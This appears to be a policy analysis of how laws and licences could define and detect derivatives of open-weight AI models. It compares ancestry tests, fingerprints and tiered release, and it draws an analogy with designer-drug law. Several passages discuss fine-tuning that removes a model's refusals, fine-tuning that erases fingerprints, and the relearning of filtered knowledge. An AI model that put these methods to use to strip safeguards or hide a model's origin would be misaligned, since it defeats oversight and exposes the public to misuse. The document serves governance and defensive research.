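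The second figure does not count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen. Chae and colleagues left the policy out because neither the models' pages nor their licences mention it. Qwen accounts for 96 of the 500 models, and counting its policy would raise the share with a use policy to 40.4 per cent. Leaving it out seems right for a study of governance, because someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face has no obvious reason to know that the policy exists.

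Chae and colleagues doubt that developers could enforce many of these terms. Open-source licences depend on copyright, which protects human authorship, whereas an automated process sets a model's weights. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, but if it does not, people do not need a copyright licence to copy them.

A developer could still sue for breach of contract if the user had agreed to the terms. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Meta is in a stronger position than most developers, because its licence incorporates the use policy and treats clicking "I Accept", or using the models, as agreement. But someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tuned Llama may never have clicked "I Accept".

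A use policy can also conflict with the licence, in which case the licence will often prevail. Apache 2.0, for example, grants broad rights and gives a complete list of conditions for redistribution, which doesn't include following a separate policy. Even when a policy is binding, its author usually can't see what people do with downloaded weights.

### A redrafted Apache licence

Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 written for models. It drops the authorship test and replaces "derivative works" with "derivative models", a term that expressly includes models made by fine-tuning, adaptation or merging with other parameters. It also includes a use policy borrowed from Llama 4. The licensor can end the licence if a user seriously breaches the policy, and the user must then stop using the model.

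The draft's definition is a clear improvement for merged models, but it still doesn't mention distillation. A developer who trains a new model on the original's outputs has to begin the new model's name with the original's name, as with Llama. Anyone who trains on the outputs of two models with such a rule can't literally obey both rules. The draft also keeps Apache's exclusion for separable works, so it remains unclear whether the definition covers adapters. Its termination clause still refers to "Derivative Works", a term the draft replaced elsewhere.

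More seriously, the licence would no longer be open source by the usual definition, which forbids restrictions on fields of use. Redrafting also cannot create copyright in weights. The new text licenses "intellectual property or other rights" instead of copyright alone, which helps only if the licensor has such rights.

### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents the most rigorous test of descent. Developers normally start training from random weights, so if two models started separately, the internal units in a layer of one should line up with those of the other only by chance. If one descends from the other, most of its units will still be in their original places.

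The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how often paired units occupy the same position. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of at least that much agreement if the models had started separately. A simpler version shuffles one model's units many times and checks whether the two models are more alike before shuffling than after. Reaching a p-value of one in a million this way takes about a million shuffles, so the pairing method is much faster.

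Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2, which gave 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, is a descendant of Llama 2 with 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5 per cent of the original amount. The tests still identified its ancestry, even though that is more than the one-third at which the European Commission starts to treat a modified model as new. Older measures are less reliable after this much further training. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that two of them gave similarity scores above 0.99 for a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 5 million tokens, but only about 0.51 for Llemma.

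The test gives exact p-values only for models with the same architecture, and only if nobody has tried to disguise the model. A second version drops both conditions. Its scores behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models, but the researchers cannot prove that they always will.

Ritch's test, Spanner, can also compare models of different sizes. It describes each layer by how that layer relates the tokens that both models recognise, then measures the angle between the two models' sets of layers. Identical models score 0 and unrelated ones about 1.57, which is a right angle in radians. Ritch assembled 117 models from 34 families, with 83 known parent–child pairs. Spanner found 82 of the 83 pairs with the cut-off set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs from different laboratories would wrongly match. It missed a small Llama model that Meta had cut down from a larger one and then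 trained by distillation. Spanner found 94 per cent of the known pairs when Ritch also counted models from the same laboratory as unrelated unless their developer had documented a link.

A regulator could afford to run such a test. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with each other would take about 17 hours, not counting download time, and cost $30. In a check of 101 parent labels on Hugging Face, two models appeared unrelated to the parent their uploaders had named. Several others matched a different relative more closely, including eight that were labelled as derived from one version of Qwen but were much closer to another. Neither mistake would matter under a rule covering the whole Qwen family, but the second kind could matter under a rule covering a single model.

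### Comparing outputs

When a company offers its model only as an online service, outsiders cannot compare weights, so they have to compare answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends varied random prompts to the suspect model, the supposed parent and unrelated control models. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than the controls do, that is evidence of descent. The test needs controls because the level of agreement depends on how much fine-tuning the suspect has had and for what purpose, so no fixed level proves descent.

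Ritch ran another output test, PhyloLM, on the same 83 pairs, using 128 mathematics prompts and 32 very short answers to each. At the same rate of false matches, PhyloLM found about 66 per cent of the pairs. The next table gives Ritch's median distances for a separate set of models. The two scales differ, so distances are comparable only within a column.

| Relationship | Distance by weights (Spanner) | Distance by outputs (PhyloLM) |
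|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Merged model and a parent | 0.146 | 0.219 |
| Model and its base after long further training | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Unrelated models from the same laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated models from different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Both tests handle fine-tuning and merging well. Long further training prevents Spanner from detecting much of the resemblance in the weights, but hides less of the resemblance in behaviour. Comparing weights doesn't help detect distillation, and Zhu and colleagues define a student and teacher as independent. The output test is little better at detecting it. In that test, the typical student was further from its teacher than two unrelated models from the same laboratory were from each other. Ritch had only seven such pairs and their distances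 varied widely, but the problem is probably general, since developers who use similar data can produce models that behave alike.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) traces a model's ancestry using internal patterns linked to refusing requests. The method matched all 76 derivatives in its test to the correct one of six base families, with merged models giving the narrowest margin. Every model in that test belonged to one of the six families, so the test could not show whether the method would wrongly match an unrelated model. A separate check on eight independently trained models found almost no similarity between them, but eight is too few to establish how often the method would lead to a false accusation.

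### Embedded fingerprints

A developer can also add a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt. If someone else's model gives the same response, it probably descends from the developer's. The fingerprint also indicates which model came first, which Spanner's distance cannot do because it is the same in both directions. But a developer cannot add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded.

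How well these fingerprints last depends on the method. In *DNF* (2026), two further rounds of fine-tuning removed one kind completely and left another fully intact. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that its fingerprint nearly always survived when the researchers merged the marked model with a mathematics model in four different ways. However, it found that what seems to be the same method that survived in *DNF* was unreliable after fine-tuning. Each paper proposes its own fingerprint, so independent tests would be stronger evidence than either result.

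### Pangu and Qwen

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The evidence came from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, in which Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer and compared how that variation rises and falls from the first layer to the last. The correlation between the two models averaged 0.927. Most other pairs they examined scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9.

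Huawei's research laboratory denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Yoon and colleagues compared only 12 models in their main table and gave no error rate. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later tested the measure on more than 110 pairs of models. Models with a shared base scored high, as they should, but the scores of independently trained models overlapped with those of models from the same series. Chen and colleagues proposed a better measure and reported that, on the hardest comparison, it had an 85 per cent chance of ranking a related pair as closer than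 an unrelated one. When Ritch tried to reproduce this result, the figure was 77 per cent.

The accusers also pointed to a line in Huawei's code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. The line suggests that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but it doesn't show where the weights came from. Apache 2.0, which covers most Qwen models, also allows reuse and requires people to keep such notices. The accusation is plausible but unproven on this evidence. Stronger tests now exist, and both models' weights are public.

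### Composer 2 and Kimi

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, released its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without naming a base model. Users soon noticed references to Moonshot's Kimi models, and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, an article on a small news site, quotes an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5" and reports that a co-founder regretted the omission. It adds that Kimi's licence requires credit only from products above certain user or revenue thresholds, so the omission was not necessarily a breach.

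Outsiders could not compare the model's weights because Cursor kept it on its own servers. They instead learned its ancestry from a stray label and an admission.

Cursor said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, or nine times the EU's one-third threshold. Composer 2 would normally count as a new model under the Commission's test, with Cursor as its provider, but it would still be a Chinese derivative under a rule based on descent.

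### Ancestry tests and drug laboratories

When a forensic chemist matches a drug to a reference sample, another laboratory can repeat the work. In *Roberts*, the chemists for both sides agreed on the facts but disagreed about their legal significance. Experts on model ancestry may disagree about the facts as well, because each method produces its own score. Ritch compares a dozen published methods that differ in what they measure and which models they work on.

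Inventors of ancestry tests have built many of the test sets used to evaluate them. Ritch believes one of these sets includes a mislabelled pair, so some of the answers used for grading may be wrong. Most of the models in Ritch's own tests are small, and nobody in that study was trying to hide a model's origin, although a defendant might.

The acceptable false-match rate also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A rate of 1 per cent may be tolerable when a developer accuses one company of copying one model, but an investigator who compared a suspect model with 1,000 possible parents would get about ten false matches. A stricter cut-off would remove most of these false matches and still catch ordinary fine-tuned models, because their scores are far from those of unrelated models, but it would miss more of the heavily retrained ones. An exact p-value is easier to adjust for the number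 of comparisons, though a lawyer would have to explain that it is not the probability that the defendant is innocent.

Technical tests could provide very good evidence that a model is an ordinary fine-tune or merge of a published model, perhaps as good as a chemist's identification of a drug. No test provides comparable evidence for a distilled model, so a court would need the developer's records, logs showing who collected the teacher model's answers, or an employee willing to testify.

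### Licences on the four tests

Courts would find current licences hard to apply. Before reaching the definition of a derivative, they would have to decide whether copyright protects weights and whether the user agreed to the terms. The responsible-AI definition gives courts the most guidance of the three because it names the techniques it covers. Once a court accepts a definition, tests of the weights can prove most cases of fine-tuning and merging.

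On paper, that licence also covers new variants better than any of the AI laws described so far, because it includes distilled models of any size or cost. But a licence applies only if the developer chose it, and most popular models have permissive ones. Enforcement also depends on the developer. Meta may see no reason to sue over a harmful derivative that doesn't damage the company, whereas police can charge someone who sells a designer drug whether or not anyone complains.

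Licences impose fairly light obligations on the makers of harmless models. The definition in Llama's licence covers all ordinary fine-tunes, but their makers mostly just have to give credit and pass on the licence terms. The heaviest condition requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence.

There is little evidence that licences change supply. Meta can end a user's licence and require them to delete the model, but can't check whether they have. Cursor did acknowledge Moonshot within four days of the launch, after its users had found the name.

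## The same five modified models under each kind of definition

The AI laws and licences described so far cover different models for different reasons, so their definitions are hard to compare directly. Applying all six kinds of definition to the same imaginary models makes the comparison easier.

Suppose a government wants to restrict AI models that can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. Model A, an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, is good at this, though it refuses most such requests. Five more models then appear, and all turn out to have the same ability.

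- The compressed copy is Model A stored at four bits per weight.
- The uncensored version is Model A after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning that stop it refusing.
- The merge is an average of two lawful models from another family, one good at programming and the other at operating a computer.
- The student is a small model trained on Model A's answers to programming questions.
- The medical version is Model A after a company has trained it further on medical texts, using half as much compute as the original training.

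| Rule | Compressed copy | Uncensored version | Merge | Student | Medical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named list: Model A | Disputed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Similarity: anything substantially similar to Model A | Caught | Caught | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Family: anything made from Model A's weights | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Effect: anything that passes a hacking test once testers have removed its refusals | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
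| Threshold: any change using over a third of the original compute | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Purpose: anything made or adapted for hacking | Missed | Disputed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Some disputes are easy to prevent. A list could explicitly include Model A at any numerical precision, which would settle whether it covers the compressed copy. Disputes under the similarity rule are harder to prevent, because the merge and the student resemble Model A in what they can do but not in their weights. A court would have to choose which comparison matters, as the court in *Roberts* did with GHB and the solvent.

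### Cheap changes under a threshold

The threshold catches only the medical version, which still refuses to help with hacking and is probably the least worrying of the five. It misses the uncensored version. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already has thousands of variants like it, with the safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of them come from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025.

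Changes that use little compute can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Most of these methods raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. The medical company's work raised Model A's total compute by only half. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks measured particular skills, but the amount of compute a change uses is a poor guide to how much the change matters.

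A purpose rule might cover the uncensored version, but that version's maker could say they removed the refusals because the original model refused too many harmless requests. Removing refusals makes a model more useful to hackers, but it doesn't show that the maker intended it for them.

### Distillation and uncertain parentage

The family rule misses the student because the student contains none of Model A's weights. This is a serious gap, since a small model can match a large one at a narrow task. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) notes that developers have used large models' outputs to train smaller, specialised models that compete with the large ones on specific tasks. The student could be as good as Model A at hacking and much worse at everything else.

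A drafter could extend the family to cover distillation, as some licences do, but someone would then have to prove that distillation had happened. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks but did much worse in government hacking tests and in mathematics. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that these gaps could be a sign of distillation. They could also appear if a developer had trained hard for the popular benchmarks, so they would be weak evidence in court.

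Extending the family would also catch some harmless models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes research in which developers suppressed an unwanted ability in a large model, then trained a new model from scratch on its outputs. The new model performed like one trained only on harmless data. Distillation can therefore remove a dangerous ability as well as pass it on, and a rule based on ancestry treats both results alike.

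The merge defeats the family rule for a simpler reason. Neither parent was restricted, so there was no forbidden ancestry to inherit.

### Ordinary models under an effect rule

Only the effect rule covers all five models, but it would also cover many that nobody made for hacking. In Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent of the tasks and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Both are general-purpose open models. A rule that restricted any model scoring 80 per cent or more would restrict both, even for ordinary programming.

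Moonshot had not set out to train a model to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability grew as the company scaled up the later stages of training, which included some security material among a broad range of coding data. A model that is very good at understanding and changing software will probably be good at breaking it.

A fixed pass mark would also catch more ordinary models each year. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models did as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) reports. If that gap holds, a mark that only the best closed models reach today will start to catch general open models within about seven months. Regulators could keep raising the mark, but they would then allow models they had recently considered too dangerous.

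China may soon face this problem. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If "tools" includes general-purpose models, a Chinese company might need permission to publish its best open weights, since anyone abroad can download them.

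Somebody also has to run the test. British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) about a week after Moonshot announced the model, but they could not do the same for the roughly 200 new derivatives of Qwen that appear each day. In practice, an effect rule would cover the student and the merge only if someone had a reason to test them.

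### Where drugs and models differ

Because people use drugs up, dealers have to keep buying more, and each purchase costs money and gives the police another chance to interfere. Britain's blanket ban seems to have reduced use among adults largely by making new drugs more expensive and less convenient to buy. A model file, by contrast, can be copied for free and does not wear out, so police could seize a thousand copies of Model A without making it any scarcer. However, running a large model still takes expensive hardware.

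Models also have many more lawful uses than most designer drugs. Britain could ban the whole nitazene family because almost nobody needed it. Even the ability to find software flaws has lawful uses, and Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old programs that nobody else inspects. Nitrous oxide, which hospitals and caterers use, is a closer parallel than spice. In the United States, publishing weights may also be protected speech, a defence that sellers of spice could not raise.

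Limits on a drug's effects are also easier to set than limits on a model's capabilities. A drug's effects vary with the dose and the person, but a model can gain new capabilities when a user connects it to a search engine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without text on certain dangerous areas of biology and found that the models could still use such information when someone supplied it. A model might therefore lack a capability when a regulator tests it but have it once a user supplies better documents or tools.

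Two other differences make the regulator's job easier. The most capable base models come from a small number of known developers. In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The number has no doubt grown since, but these developers publish under their own names and want the credit, unlike people who make new opioids.

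The second advantage is that most derivatives inherit their abilities. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper" on top. Testing Model A thoroughly would therefore show what most of its compressed copies and cheap fine-tunes could do. Chemists cannot be as confident about an untested relative of fentanyl, because a small change can make a compound inactive or much stronger.

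Heavy further training is an important exception. Kimi K3.1 Pro starts from the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning, yet it scored 81 per cent on the hacking test, against K3's 33.3. Anyone who had tested only K3 would have badly underestimated its successor. A compute threshold helps find changes on that scale, though it misses those that take little compute.

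### The case for rejecting the comparison

Someone could accept all this and still conclude that designer drugs are a poor source of lessons for AI. Drug laws pursue variants because each new variant can poison people. With AI, the dangerous ability is usually in the base model already. Once Model A is public, even a perfect definition of its derivatives would leave the original on thousands of computers, and anyone could make an uncensored version in private. Lawmakers who study spice may spend years refining the definition of a derivative when the decision that matters is whether to allow Model A's release.

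On this view, the rules for medicines and aircraft are better guides. Williams and colleagues describe how the maker of a generic medicine must show that it is equivalent to the original before selling it, and how anyone who significantly changes a certified aircraft must get the change certified. Regulators in both fields act before the product reaches the public, and they treat minor changes more lightly than major ones.

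The objection is right about timing, and a law on derivatives can do little about private copies. But a rule about release also needs definitions. A government that stops a company from publishing Model A must decide whether the company may publish a compressed copy, a student model or next year's version. Williams and colleagues point out that if a law banned only the original developer from training on certain data, the developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. This is like adding a fluorine atom to JWH-018. Regulators of medicines mostly avoid this problem because every new medicine needs approval, but few people would want to require approval for each of the more than three million models on Hugging Face.

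Drug law's history also partly supports the objection, since the bans closed shops much more readily than they stopped street dealers. That history is therefore a better guide to how people will get around a definition than to how well police could enforce one against files.

### Developers or modifiers

Williams and colleagues set out three options. Governments can regulate the people who modify models, require the original developers to guard against modifications, or add no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary lawsuits. Lawsuits have the advantage of dealing only with harm that has happened, but the victim would have to show that a modification caused the harm and that the developer was careless, usually without access to the developer's records.

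The second option suits hosted models better than open ones. The table lists six of the duties that Williams and colleagues suggest for original developers and shows what would remain of each after a model is published.

| Duty on the original developer | If the model stays on its servers | If it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test what modifications could do | Possible at any time | Most useful before release |
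| Leave a safety margin for later changes | Possible | Possible, but must be set before release |
| Monitor fine-tuning and cut off misuse | Possible | Not possible |
| Limit how much fine-tuning customers do | Possible | Not possible |
| Check who the customers are | Possible | Only if downloads are restricted |
| Tell modifiers which changes are risky | Possible | Possible |

Williams and colleagues still expect duties on original developers to be necessary, and they recommend watching for harm from modified models before regulating the modifiers. If such regulation becomes necessary, they suggest limiting it to people who modify a model that is already regulated. It would apply if those people had knowingly weakened the model's safeguards significantly or had another reason, such as using a large amount of compute, to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. They would then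 have to register and show either that the risk had not risen too far or that they had dealt with it.

This test sorts the five models more sensibly than most of the rules in the first table. It covers the uncensored version but not the compressed copy. The medical version would probably be covered because of its compute, but the company might only have to show that Model A's original safety assessment still held. The merge and the student would probably not be covered, because neither is a modification of a regulated model.

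It would work best against companies, since somebody who uploads an uncensored model under a false name is unlikely to register it first. A lighter record-keeping duty might be more useful. Under EU food law, each business must be able to name its supplier and its business customers, and Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could similarly record which model they started from and what they changed. Those records would often settle a model's parentage without an ancestry test.

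Even when regulating modifiers works, it could also push small companies out of the market, because they find compliance harder than large companies do. Strict duties on the original developer can have a similar effect if the developer responds by forbidding all modifications.

### Tiered release

Developers have several options between publishing weights to everyone and keeping them secret. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan and colleagues propose that developers decide how openly to release each model based on how safe they have shown it to be. Most models would stay fully open. For a model above a set level of risk, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can't obtain the weights.

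Sandboxes are safer because a credentialed researcher who has the file can leak it, and one leak is enough to make the model public for good. But sandboxes rule out some of the work that makes open weights valuable, including running a model privately on one's own machines. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

The plan depends on agreeing what counts as safe, and New Zealand's approval system failed partly because nobody settled that. Developers currently decide for themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the modified version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. This was a good test of what a hostile modifier could do. But the standard was relative to other models, so each release makes the next one easier to justify. DeepSeek and Alibaba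 published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

Moonshot's stated principle is also relative. The company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That lag gives defenders some time to prepare, but three months may not be enough, and the level of capability the principle permits will rise whenever a closed model improves.

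### Filtering training data

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls this one of the most durable defences, because fine-tuning cannot restore an ability the model never learned.

In the main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues listed terms associated with biological threats and removed training documents that contained at least two of them. In some versions, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to put the missing knowledge back.

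Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and their other abilities did not suffer. This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data. A determined modifier could use much more and remain far below the EU's one-third threshold. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplying the information directly.

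Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made relearning harder still by adding steps to the original training that worsened the model's predictions of medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. A model with a billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model.

Hacking is harder to filter than biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists cybersecurity attack and defence as a case where harmful and useful skills are closely connected, and it cites a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Moonshot's results suggest the same. It removed security material from the middle stage of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and from reinforcement learning, but the model was built on Kimi K3, so the earliest training had already happened.

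Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the material. Each had three attempts to take control of recent versions of software such as the Linux kernel, given the source code and a short hint. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released one 81 per cent. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model was still very good at hacking. Someone who completely undid the filtering would gain less than ten percentage points on these tasks.

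Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison. A regulator could require it before release and also ask how much fine-tuning would restore the missing ability, which Moonshot's figures do not cover. This requirement would fall on a few dozen known companies, and the answer would apply to most of the derivatives that other people later made.
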